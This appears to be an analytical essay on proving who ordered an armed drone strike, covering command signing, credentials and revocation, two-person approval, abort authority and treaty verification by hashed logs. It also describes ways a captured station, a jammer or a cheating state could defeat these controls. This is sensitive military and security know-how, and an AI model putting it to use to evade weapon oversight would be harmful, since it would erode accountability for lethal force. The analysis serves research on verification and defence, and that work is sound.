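Suppose the operator denies approving the attack, and the army produces the drone's log with the approval and its valid message authentication code (MAC). The drone could rely on the MAC at the time because it had not written the message itself, so the only other holder of the key must have. A court cannot rule out that the drone wrote the message, because the MAC would be the same whichever of them had made it. Anyone at headquarters with a copy of the key could also have made it.

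Rebolo and colleagues use a separate key for each direction of the link. This stops an enemy from sending a station's own message back to it as if it came from the drone, but both ends still hold both keys.

A digital signature shows which private key signed a command, but not who used the key. Someone may have copied the key or used an unlocked console, or malicious software may have had the console sign an approval that the operator never saw. The term non-repudiation, which cryptographers use to mean that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed, therefore overstates what a signature proves.

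In the prototype by Rebolo and colleagues, a certificate authority, the office that vouches for each machine's identity, generates every machine's private key. The machines receive their keys in configuration files before the mission, so copies of the keys can exist from the start. Even if a station signed its commands, the certificate authority could have produced the same signatures. A security chip that generates the key pair internally and releases only the public key would remove this doubt. To connect the key to a person, the station could require a smart card and a PIN for each approval. Rebolo and colleagues also describe a scheme by Wen and others that protects keys with a user's biometric data.

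An operator can still claim afterwards that someone had stolen the key. If an outside witness had signed a root covering the approval before the operator reported the theft, the investigator would know that the approval came before the report, but not whether it came before the alleged theft.

Signing every message would overload a slow radio, but an attack includes only a few decisive commands. Signing the approval would add little more than a tenth of a second. For an abort, where even that delay may matter, the station could immediately send the command with a short MAC for the drone to act on, then send the signature for the investigator to rely on.

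### What a stripped log loses

Under MAVLink's guidance, programs should remove a message's signing fields and clear the flag that marks it as signed before writing it to a telemetry log. An investigator reading the log then cannot recheck the tag or tell a signed approval from an unsigned one. MAVLink allows drones to accept unsigned messages under some settings, and even incorrectly signed ones, for instance to help an owner find a lost vehicle whose key is corrupted. The stripped log therefore cannot show whether an approval passed any check.

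The link identifier would have shown which channel the command used, and perhaps which console sent it. The timestamp would have added the sender's clock reading to the drone's own log, so for the abort that log would have contained both the sending time, 14:02:11.5, and the arrival time, 14:02:12.4. Without the timestamp, the 0.9-second delay can't be established without the station's log, which is the one an operator under suspicion could most easily have changed.

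The tag would have ruled out an outsider without the key as the sender of the approval, which matters if the state blames an enemy transmitter, though it could not have shown which key holder sent it.

Hiding recorded tags from attackers helps if the key comes from a weak passphrase, because an attacker with the tags could test guesses against them. A random 32-byte key has too many possible values for this to work.

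The guidance also allows a program either to omit the message that installs a new key from the log or to log it with the key overwritten by a fixed value. Logging the message is better for an investigator because it preserves the time of the key change without revealing the key.

### Identity from one office, permission from another

The New Command and Control System (NC2S), a prototype by Rebolo and colleagues, separates identity from permission. A certificate, signed by the certificate authority, ties a machine's name and network address to its public key. A credential, signed by the senior tactical commander, specifies what one machine may do to another. It contains the type of link, both machines' public keys, a capacity string that lists the permitted operations, and the times of issue and expiry.

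Without the capacity string, these fields and the signature come to 145 bytes, which the tactical radio could carry in 0.23 to 0.31 seconds. Before the drone accepts a station's credential, it checks that:

1. it holds a current revocation list, which names cancelled credentials;
2. the credential is of the right type for this link;
3. the commander's signature is valid;
4. the present time lies between issue and expiry;
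5. the two public keys belong to the machines in this session;
6. the credential is not on the revocation list.

A mission file then translates the capacity string into the types of message the station may send. The scheme borrows from a NATO standard that grades how much control a station has over a vehicle. The drone checks only the type of each message, so a station authorized to approve attacks can approve one on any truck unless the mission file contains further limits.

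Credentials are better evidence than the commands given under them. A commander's signature on a credential can prove years later that a station had firing rights from 13:00 to 15:00, for example, but the MAC on an approval cannot prove that the station used those rights.

Permissions also have to stay within limits as they pass down a chain of command. In NC2S, a deputy commander can relay credentials but cannot issue them. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a paper on fleets of cooperating robots, gives the general rule that A may not direct C just because A may direct B and B may direct C. Each link needs its own valid permission. The paper also distinguishes the right to request an action from the right to carry it out. A drone may have to refuse a request from an entitled station, for example because the target is outside the drone's permitted area.

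Letting only one commander sign credentials makes the rules clear, but if that commander's terminal were lost, nobody could renew the credentials. Rebolo and colleagues propose letting deputies sign credentials within set limits in a later version.

### Handing over control

A commander can transfer control of a vehicle between stations in two ways. If the new station is not yet connected, the commander revokes the old station's credential and orders the new station to connect. If both stations are already connected, the commander sends them new credentials that let one control the vehicle and the other only monitor it. The stations keep their existing session keys, which saves time.

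In the four-computer prototype, one computer served as both the second control station and the deputy commander. Rebolo and colleagues repeated each measurement of connection and handover seven times.

| Operation | All links on Wi-Fi | Commander's links on tactical radio |
|---|---|---|
| Commander connects to a station | 298 ms | 16.1 s |
| Commander connects to a station through the deputy | 0.57 s | 18.7 s |
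| Station connects to the vehicle on the commander's order | 275 ms | 1.19 s |
| Handover by revocation | 275–304 ms | 1.20–1.82 s |
| Handover by changed credentials | 49–87 ms | 0.97–1.84 s |

Setting up the commander's link took 16 seconds, but this needs to happen only once. The 1.19 seconds for the vehicle presumably exclude that setup. If the last hop to the vehicle had used the tactical radio instead of Wi-Fi, connecting to it might have taken about as long as setting up the commander's link.

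The handover times are calculated limits, not measurements of a complete handover. The lower figure assumes the two steps overlap fully, and the upper figure adds them. Neither includes the time the commander takes to press the buttons. Changing credentials is clearly faster on Wi-Fi, but it loses this advantage on the radio because the radio's delay outweighs the work the method saves.

During a handover by revocation, the drone may briefly have no controller. If the new station cannot reach the drone, it retries up to three times at 20-second intervals, so the gap could last a minute. If the commander had started such a handover just before the operator's abort, the drone would have rejected the abort because the operator's station no longer had permission, even though that operator knew more about the truck than anyone else. A safer handover would let the old station abort until the new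 operator confirms having control.

### When a revocation does not arrive

An army revokes permissions mostly when something has gone wrong, such as the capture of a station, and the enemy then has a strong reason to block the revocation. NC2S broadcasts each revocation list, and every machine that receives a newer list passes it on, so the enemy has to block every route to a machine to keep the list from reaching it.

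The prototype's 400-millisecond age limit is shorter than the radio's average one-way delay, so it could block the list even without enemy interference. Yet the measured revocations worked. This may be because two machines compare clocks when they connect, which sets the baseline for judging later timestamps. If that baseline already includes the usual delay, the limit restricts only departures from it. The small variations in delay on a lightly used radio would then pass, but the much larger swings on an overloaded one could still cause the drone to reject a genuine revocation. Rebolo and colleagues do not say whether the baseline includes the delay, and an army adopting the design would need to know.

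If no revocation list gets through, the drone keeps obeying the captured station until the station's credential expires. A station captured at 14:00 with a credential valid until 15:00 could give orders for an hour. Five-minute credentials would shorten this period, but the drone would then stop accepting its legitimate operator's commands whenever jamming blocked a renewal.

The commander could instead issue a fresh signed list of cancelled credentials every 30 seconds, and the drone could refuse weapon commands whenever its newest list was more than a minute old. A list with one cancelled credential takes about 112 bytes, so this would use less than 1% of the radio's capacity. Revocation would have a firm deadline, but a jammer could prevent attacks by blocking the lists. Refusing a valid weapon command is usually better than obeying one sent with a cancelled credential. The drone could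 apply a looser rule to an order to fly home.

Revoking a station's rights does not stop an attack the station has already approved. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, a revocation takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt a running action. If an armed drone followed the same rule, a commander who discovered that an intruder controlled the station would have to send an abort as well as a revocation.

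### An authorised station that misbehaves

Credentials do not protect against a disgruntled operator or an intruder who has taken over a station with full rights. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) presents DATUM, a checker built for this case. It compares the messages between station and drone with a formal description of who may send what, in which order and with which values.

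One of their examples concerns flight plans. The station announces that it will send *N* waypoints, and the drone then requests them one at a time. DATUM's rule, slightly simplified, is:

station → drone: COUNT(*N*), where *N* ≥ 1

drone → station: REQUEST(*x*), where *x* = *i* and *i* < *N*

station → drone: ITEM(*y*), where *y* = *x*

The counter *i* starts at 0 and rises by one after each item, and the upload succeeds only when *i* = *N*. Users had reported a drone running ArduPilot that accepted fewer waypoints than announced. Waypoints from an earlier failed upload stayed in its memory, and it began to follow the old plan mid-mission.

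Other rules depend on the drone's state. PX4 lets a station set the maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the drone may tilt, as high as 1,800 degrees a second. Earlier researchers crashed a drone at 221 degrees a second by first raising two related settings. Each command was within its permitted range, and only the combination was dangerous.

In a simulated mission of 100 waypoints, DATUM raised the delay per message from about 30 to 57 microseconds on ArduPilot and from 21 to 58 on PX4, and used nearly 14 megabytes of extra memory. The delay is negligible compared with the 2 to 5 milliseconds that Amorim and colleagues give for a typical radio link, but a small flight controller doesn't have that much memory.

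An intruder who also controls the drone's operating system could route commands around the checker. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to prevent this. It runs the network software and the flight software in separate compartments under seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it keeps its compartments apart. In simulation, the combined system raised the delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 on PX4, mostly because of the compartments. It detected all three attacks tested. The researchers had written rules for those attacks, so the result shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence about unforeseen attacks.

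A formal rule can also be wrong. In DATUM's parachute example, the text requires the drone to be above a minimum altitude before the parachute opens, but the printed formula requires it to be at or below that altitude. A checker that enforced the formula would permit the parachute only when the drone was too low. Even a correct rule can block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues note that a skilled operator might open the parachute against the rules to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

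For the invented engagement, an engineer could write similar rules for weapon commands:

drone → station: PICTURE(*x*)

station → drone: APPROVE(*y*), where *y* = *x* and the target lies inside the tasked area

A further rule could allow one release per approval and none after an abort. These rules would stop a compromised station from approving a target that the drone had never shown it, or from using one approval twice. They would not have prevented the strike on the truck, because the drone sent a picture, the station approved that target, and the drone fired at it, all in the proper order. The values that the checker can compare do not include whether the truck was civilian.

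### Requiring two people

An army can guard against a single bad decision by requiring a second person to agree. Nuclear weapons are the best-developed precedent. In the 1960s the United States began fitting weapons overseas with permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a closely held code. Frankel (1990) wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that they "separate possession of weapons from permission to use them". The locks are meant to guard against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but the original motive was to keep control of weapons based with allies, according to Bellovin (2004) in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

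The requirement that two people act together comes from controls other than the code lock itself. The U.S. Air Force's Two-Person Concept forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that to launch a Minuteman missile, both members of a crew must turn their keys together, and a second crew must do the same. According to the National Park Service, the switches in one crew's capsule were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The Department of the Air Force (2023) also requires designs that prevent any single operator from transmitting the authorisation and launch signal.

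A drone can enforce the same rule by demanding two signatures from two different keys. Together they take 128 bytes, or 0.20 to 0.27 seconds on the tactical radio. A threshold signature achieves this with a single signature of ordinary size. In a two-of-three scheme, a trusted dealer hides the private key *s* in a straight line,

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*·*x*

where *a* is random and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Three officers receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). One value reveals nothing about *s*, because a suitable *a* exists for every possible *s*. Two values determine the line. For example, *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2).

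The officers do not need to reassemble the key. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes *z* = *r* + *c*·*s*, where *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. Officers 1 and 2 can each compute a part:

*z₁* = *r₁* + 2*c*·*f*(1)

*z₂* = *r₂* − *c*·*f*(2)

The sum is (*r₁* + *r₂*) + *c*·*s*, which is a valid signature under the full key. Practical schemes also protect against cheating participants, and some do not need the dealer.

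The drone checks one short signature that proves two of the three officers agreed, and it does not need to know which two. The signature does not identify them, which is a drawback in an inquiry. Where responsibility matters, two separate signatures are worth the extra tenth of a second.

A second approval helps only if it is independent of the first. Two keys on one compromised console give no more protection than one. Similarly, if two officers look at the same picture with the same wrong label, "military truck", they may make the same mistake. In the invented engagement, the commander signed the search order and the operator approved the target, so two people took part, but only the operator judged whether the truck was a valid target.

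Two-person approval is also harder to apply to drones than to missiles, because a missile crew may never launch, while a drone unit may attack many times a day, against targets that move while a second officer is still checking them. Two-person approval suits planned attacks and attacks near civilians better than the defence of troops under fire. Soldiers may also resist it. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders in 1990 were "implacably opposed" to permissive action links, even though the navy's weapons did not have them.

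### Who may stop an attack

It seems that fewer people should be able to start an attack than to stop one. Pilots who support ground troops already work this way. According to Fighter Sweep, any participant can call off an attack by saying "abort" three times over the radio, unless they have agreed on a secret abort code instead. The check-in form in the U.S. Marine Corps' *NATO Close Air Support Formats* has one line for authentication and another for the abort code.

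Frankel proposed a system that could destroy a nuclear missile in flight after an unauthorised launch. He argued that only those entitled to order a launch can decide which launches are unauthorised. If a president delegated the power to launch a missile, the power to destroy it would have to be delegated to the same level.

His main concern was that an enemy could use the abort codes to disarm the United States. An enemy guessing a 32-bit code, with 100 attempts permitted, would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Spies were the greater danger, so he suggested splitting each code among several centres and requiring a set number of the pieces to rebuild it. As a last resort, a separate "disable code" would permanently switch off a missile's abort system once the decision to attack was irrevocable. Stolen abort codes would then be useless, but the United States could no longer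 abort the missile to correct a mistake.

Existing missile controls balance these dangers. According to Costlow's *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (2024), each launch centre can order a launch inhibited, and the Air Force requires software safeguards that make inhibiting a launch far easier than enabling one. But several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, as Wiese notes, so a single centre can pause a launch but not veto it.

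The right balance for a drone depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that an abort is genuine, *L* the harm of ignoring a genuine one and *D* the harm of obeying a false one. Obeying is better when *p*·*L* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*D*, which means when

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the drone should obey any abort that has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a town, the two may be equally bad, and the threshold rises to 50%. The case for easy aborts is strong for most drone attacks because an operator can approve the attack again, but a missile that has destroyed itself can't be restored.

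Abort commands should be authenticated even if they require less authority than attack commands. A pilot can question an unfamiliar voice that calls "abort", but a drone that obeyed unauthenticated aborts would let an enemy stop every attack with a cheap transmitter. A commander could issue abort-only credentials to the supervisor, ground observers and nearby allied units. NC2S's capacity strings could express this permission. An enemy who captured an observer's radio could then halt attacks until the commander revoked its credential, but could not start one.

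An observer beside the road who saw that the truck was civilian could have stopped the attack without first reaching the operator. If the commander wanted to proceed despite an abort, the drone could require two new signed approvals. The log would then show who had tried to stop the attack and which two people had overruled them.

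## Human control: showing afterwards that a person ordered the attack

Suppose a foreign government claims that nobody ordered the attack in the hypothetical engagement and that the drone chose the truck itself. The state can produce the operator's signed approval, but it controls the signing keys, so outsiders need evidence that the state could not have changed since the attack. The method for providing that evidence must also keep it secret, because no army will send live video and orders to a treaty body during a war.

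In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a method that does both. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on armed robots. The treaty they proposed would ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. For every other attack by a robotic weapon, an accountable person would have to select the target and decide to engage it.

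Human control here means that a person ordered the attack and had enough information to judge it. Under Gubrud and Altmann's standard, a commander who cannot tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment must hold fire. A machine's label of "military truck" would therefore not count, and the image would have to be clear enough for the commander to make the distinction.

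### Checking attacks instead of weapons

The argument for the scheme runs as follows:

1. Inspectors cannot show that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, because its owner can change the software after they leave.
2. An attack ordered from a console can leave one record at the console and another on the weapon.
3. If a treaty body holds hashes of both records, the state cannot alter them unnoticed, and the body learns nothing about their contents.
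4. An approval can have caused a weapon to fire only if it came first, so the time at the console must be earlier than the time of firing.

Gubrud and Altmann compare giving a semi-autonomous weapon full autonomy to throwing a switch. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann adds that armies would consider inspections of their control software much too intrusive, and that even a clean result could soon be out of date. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

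*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) would have states prove that a person controlled each use of force, instead of proving that they own no autonomous weapons.

### The attack on the truck under the scheme

The console and the drone would each carry two recorders, a black box and a glass box. The black box stores the full data, and the state keeps it. The glass box stores only hashes and times, and its hardware and software are open to inspection.

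| Time | Black boxes | Glass boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Console stores the picture, a film of the operator's hands and screen, the approval, and codes for the operator and commander | Console stores a hash of that record and the time |
| By about 14:02:10.9 | | Drone receives and stores the console's hash and time |
| 14:02:12.0 | Drone stores its sensor data and the release | Drone stores a hash of that data and the time of release |
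| Next inspection | | Treaty body copies the hashes and times |
| Months later | State hands over the records on request | Treaty body hashes them and compares |

Gubrud and Altmann call the combination of the console's hash and time a "use of force identifier". Sending an identifier with a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte time would take 64 to 84 milliseconds on the tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested. The drone's glass box can detect the release on its own or receive a signal from the weapon.

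The treaty body could see from the glass boxes alone that the approval came two seconds before the release. The console's identifier aboard the drone would also show that the console and the drone were in contact. The body would ask for the full records only after they had lost their military value, which Altmann expects to take months but probably not much more than a year.

This evidence might not include the abort. In the 2013 version, the record ends with the command to engage. Altmann's later version continues until "shortly after" that command. The operator sent the abort 1.5 seconds after the command, so if the record stopped after one second, the treaty body would receive genuine, unaltered proof that a person had ordered the attack but would not learn that the same person had tried to stop it. The record should therefore run until the weapon hits, or each abort should have its own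 identifier.

For weapons that explode on their target, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before the attack and that the station compute and store both hashes. All the evidence would then be in one place and would depend on the radio link. If the link failed on the final approach, the station would have no data from the seconds in which software might have switched targets. Altmann lists the rules for these weapons as future work.

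### What the hashes leave open

The glass box hashes whatever the console sends it, so a hash cannot show that a record was true when the box received it. For example, software could issue the approval while the console sent old or computer-generated video of an operator's hands.

The same problem exists for nuclear weapons. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) designed a system in which the United States and Russia would send each other a hash whenever a warhead moved or underwent maintenance. They acknowledge that the system relies on accurate inventories, but they expect both countries to keep them because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose false records. An army has less to lose from a false record of a drone attack, because it can keep the true record for its own use and nobody will need the false one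 to find a weapon.

An approval logged before a shot is weak evidence that the approval caused it. The drone's software might have decided to fire at 14:02:12.0 whatever the operator did, and both glass boxes would contain the same entries as if the approval had caused the shot. A state could exploit this by having operators press "approve" every few seconds, so that every shot followed an approval. Linking each approval to one picture, and checking that picture against the drone's record of what it hit, would make this much harder.

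The logs may also show events in the wrong sequence. If the drone's clock ran more than two seconds slow, the release would appear to precede the approval, and a properly approved attack would look autonomous. The drone's glass box can avoid this by recording when the console's identifier arrived, so that one clock times both the arrival and the release. A stricter design would make approval a condition of firing by blocking the release until a fresh identifier for that target had arrived, but a broken glass box would then disable the weapon.

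*Unregistered weapons* leave no hash. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and allow periodic inspections of its glass box. Kallenborn (2025) reports in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. At ten minutes a drone, inspecting a million would take one person about 83 working years. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone but doubtful for a cheap one that flies once.

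*Guessable records* can reveal their contents through their hashes. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a way for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites without disclosing them at once. They divide the map into 151,200 points and commit to what is at each one. A laptop could hash every one of those locations in under a second, so a bare hash of a site's location would give the location away. The remedy is to add a random value *r* before hashing,

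*hash* = H(*r* ‖ *record*)

and to disclose *r* only with the record.

A state may want to disclose only part of a record, such as the operator's code. Gubrud and Altmann intend to allow this, but a single hash over the whole record can be checked only by someone who has the whole record. Perry and Zhukov solve the problem by hashing each field separately, with its own random value, and joining the hashes in a Merkle tree. The random values are essential because short fields, unlike a whole video, are easy to guess.

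A thief who stole the treaty body's database would learn how often each console had ordered attacks and when, because the identifiers contain readable times. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The scheme would have to hide the times as well, as Perry and Zhukov do for warhead movements.

The state could also have staged the record in advance. Philippe and colleagues guard against stale declarations by including a nonce from an outside party. If the treaty body broadcast a new nonce every hour and each console added it to its records, nobody could prepare a false film of an attack a week early. The treaty body also has to collect the hashes quickly, to limit how long after an attack a state could replace the record. Until it has them, the only protection is the glass box's resistance to tampering by its owner.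 Altmann suggests a secure remote download for states that want more frequent checks than site visits allow.

### Approval without judgement

Even when a record accurately shows that a person approved an attack, that person may not have considered it. The most discussed case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to find suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of it by journalist Yuval Abraham, based on the testimony of six intelligence officers.

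According to the extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had listed each person or examining the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The Lieber Institute cites reports of at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks and an error rate of 10%. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. At that error rate, about 3,700 recommendations would have been wrong, and checking that the target was male would have caught few of them.

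The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack (IDF, 2024). Its procedures require an analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide on the strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. They do not allow an attack based solely on inclusion in the database.

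These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did during one period of the war. An army can require careful review and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. Internal records could help settle the matter if they show how long each analyst had a file open and what intelligence they read, but outsiders have neither those records nor hashes of them.

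The glass-box scheme would not have captured this evidence either, because it records the console used to operate the weapon. Reviews of suggestions like Lavender's happen earlier, in an intelligence office. If a remotely operated drone had carried out such a strike, its record could show an operator with a valid key correctly attacking an approved target. To cover the judgement behind the attack, the record would have to begin when the machine first suggested the target.

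A longer recorded delay before approval would still be hard to interpret. Five seconds may be enough to recognise a tank that is firing, while an operator who has to wait a minute before approving may not spend it assessing the target. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring one deliberate action to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. In the invented engagement, this would have given the operator a second chance to notice the mistake, but operators could also come to perform both actions out of habit.

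Exercises may provide better evidence than records of real attacks. An army could show its operators a series of pictures, some of them mislabelled, and count how many of the mislabelled ones they reject. If the operators approved nearly all of those, their approvals in combat would deserve little weight. *White paper* (2026), which concerns the transfer of civilian research to defence, calls meaningful human control "not yet a validated interface". It points out that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect, and proposes testing override and abort controls with real operators under realistic conditions by 2029–2030.

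### Catching a state that cheats

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, but they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. The trail includes the film of the operator's hands and screen, and physical keys that the operator and the commander must each keep under personal control. The weapon will not work without these keys. A state that wanted to disguise many autonomous attacks would have to fake the film, the key codes and the sensor data consistently every time.

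Random checks make this riskier. If a fraction *f* of a state's records is false and the treaty body examines *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 100 at random have a 63% chance of picking at least one false record, and those who check 300 have a 95% chance. They would still have to recognise that the record was false.

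Random checks cannot find an attack that left no identifier, because the treaty body chooses from the identifiers it holds. Finding such an attack requires a challenge, in which the body names the attack and demands its record. Philippe and colleagues propose the same for nuclear sites. If the United States suspected a location, North Korea would have to prove that it had declared the site or accept a special inspection. After the report that the truck was civilian, the treaty body could ask for the record of an attack on that road at about 14:02. The state would have to produce a record that matches a deposited hash, or deny that the drone was its own.

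Altmann suggests two signs that could prompt a challenge, one of which is a reaction too fast for a person. On the tactical radio, where a round trip takes nearly a second, a drone that fires 0.3 seconds after a vehicle comes into view cannot have waited for an approval. On a faster link, the difference in reaction time between a person and a machine would be smaller.

The other sign is an attack that would need an unrealistic number of operators. If 300 drones struck separate targets within a minute, and each decision took 20 seconds, the state would need 100 operators. Kallenborn notes that drones following preset routes could look similar, so observers should look for drones that change their behaviour in response to events.

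A state could avoid both signs by slowing its drones and sending fewer of them, but it would give up the speed and numbers that make autonomy attractive. It would still gain weapons that can attack through jamming. The defender may then have the best evidence, because it knows when its jammer was on. A drone that picked a new target during jamming probably had no operator, unless it was trailing an optical fibre.

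### Examining the drone

Kallenborn proposes collecting evidence from the drones that armies lose in large numbers. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and video, and examine the electronics. A drone that has no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacked without an operator. Investigators do not need the owner's cooperation, so they can examine the unregistered weapons that the glass-box scheme misses.

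Kallenborn acknowledges that this method has limits. Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators lack the reference copies of software that exist for many commercial models. The electronics also usually show only what a drone could do. The drone in the invented engagement carries software that finds and classifies vehicles, so its wreckage would look suspicious even though an operator approved the attack. The enemy often recovers the wreckage, and could edit the log before publishing it. A hash deposited by the drone's owner would expose such an edit, if the drone had sent the hash before it was lost.

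Kallenborn treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) cautions that ordinary processors can also run AI software, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. This caution seems right for the cheap drones that armies lose most often, but the absence of a chip would be stronger evidence in a large, fast aircraft.

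Mittelsteadt's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, covers several ways to inspect weapons before they are used.

| Method | What inspectors would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Read only the code that controls the weapon, and trace where its orders come from | Builders have not divided existing weapons in this way |
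| Chip inspection | Look for processors made for AI | Ordinary processors may be enough |
| Hash of the code | Compare the code's hash with one taken at an earlier inspection | A harmless update changes the hash too |
| Obfuscated code | Keep a scrambled but working copy for comparison | The best methods in 2021 took about a day to break |
| Radiation monitoring | Listen for changes in the faint radio signals that a computer emits as it runs | Wear, power lines and jammers also change the signals |

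Radiation monitoring has some experimental support. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a nearly identical method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. They were not looking for autonomous modes, and Mittelsteadt says the method needs further study for machine-learning software, which may change as it runs.

Verification zones are the most useful addition to the glass-box scheme because they address its weakness in showing what caused the weapon to fire. All orders to the weapon would pass through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts the order to fire only from a source under human control. Inspectors could read that program without seeing the rest of the drone's software, and could later compare its hash to check that it had not changed. As long as the checkpoint stayed in place and nothing could bypass it, the weapon could not fire without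 approval. Mittelsteadt would also allow a mixed version in which AI supplies the target's coordinates and a person gives the order to fire. This version would satisfy the inspectors even if the person approved every target within seconds.

### Whether anyone has shown that it works

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission opposed a global ban but asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop technical means of verification. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), however, thought that intrusive inspections, limits on visible features such as size and payload, or restrictions on computing hardware might work in some cases.

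*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains the difficulty by comparing it with nuclear treaties. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement of an AI system would reveal a harmful outcome in advance.

Gubrud and Altmann largely agree with the commission about advance checks, which is why they propose to verify attacks afterwards. The commission's judgement is therefore a weaker objection to their scheme than it first appears. But there seems to be no public prototype or trial of their design. Eleven years after the original paper, Altmann listed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating as future work.

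The nearest working system is the one for warheads. A team that included Perry and Zhukov showed a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023. In tests they published later, committing to an update took 157 milliseconds and produced 79 bytes. The system hashes everything with both an American and a Russian function, so that neither country has to trust the other's. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that an update obeys the treaty's rules, without revealing the update. Preparing each proof took about 37 minutes on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and checking it took 23 milliseconds.

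A state could use such a proof to show that approval came before the weapon's release and that both keys were valid, without naming the operator or the place. The thirty-seven minutes it takes would be far too long in combat, but not for a review months later. The proof would cover only rules written down in advance, and it could not show whether the operator had looked at the truck. The tests ran on servers with realistic but invented data, so they do not show whether a recorder could survive on a drone and resist tampering by its owner.

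Altmann considers political will a bigger obstacle than technology. States could deposit hashes with an intermediary that both sides trust even before they agree on a treaty. The intermediary would later confirm that a published recording was authentic. Armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so a first trial would mainly need the glass boxes and someone to hold the hashes.

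## After-action review: reconstructing an engagement from its records

An after-action review reconstructs an operation to learn from it or investigate it, and this takes more than an unaltered list of commands. In the invented engagement, even if the logs are intact and hashes held by outsiders confirm that the operator approved the attack at 14:02:10.0, the reviewer still has to explain why the software labelled a civilian truck as military, why the operator accepted the label and then tried to abort 1.5 seconds later, and why the abort came too late.

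### What to record

| Record | What it could settle about the truck |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor input | Whether anything in the picture marked the truck as civilian |
| Software and model version, identified by a hash | Whether the drone was running the classifier that the army had tested |
| Settings | How high a score the classifier needed before it proposed a target |
| Every classification, with its score | Whether "military truck" won clearly or narrowly, and whether the label changed from frame to frame |
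| The operator's screen | Whether the operator saw the scores and a sharp picture, or a blurred picture and a label |
| Link quality | Whether a weak signal, jamming or a full message queue delayed the abort |
| Weapon status | When the release became irreversible, which may be earlier than 14:02:12.0 |

Suppose the classifier gave "military truck" a score of 0.62 and "civilian truck" 0.35, and the console displayed only the winning label. The operator could not have known how close the result was, so the reviewer would question the people who designed the display. If the console displayed both scores, the reviewer would ask why the operator approved anyway. But a score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of being right only if tests on similar pictures have shown that about 62% of those given this score were military trucks.

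Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder for AI software agents that stores similar facts about each action: the action the model proposed, the verdict of any safety rule, the exact prompt the approving person saw, the command that ran, its effects, and hashes of the software involved. Keeping these in separate fields makes the log much easier to search. In their tests, a structured query about safety rules returned only relevant entries, while about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

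Aviation has the longest experience with such records. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, including the pilots' control movements, the positions of the control surfaces and the autopilot settings. These data show what the pilots and the aircraft did, but investigators rely on cockpit voice recordings and, if the pilots survive, interviews to learn why the pilots acted as they did.

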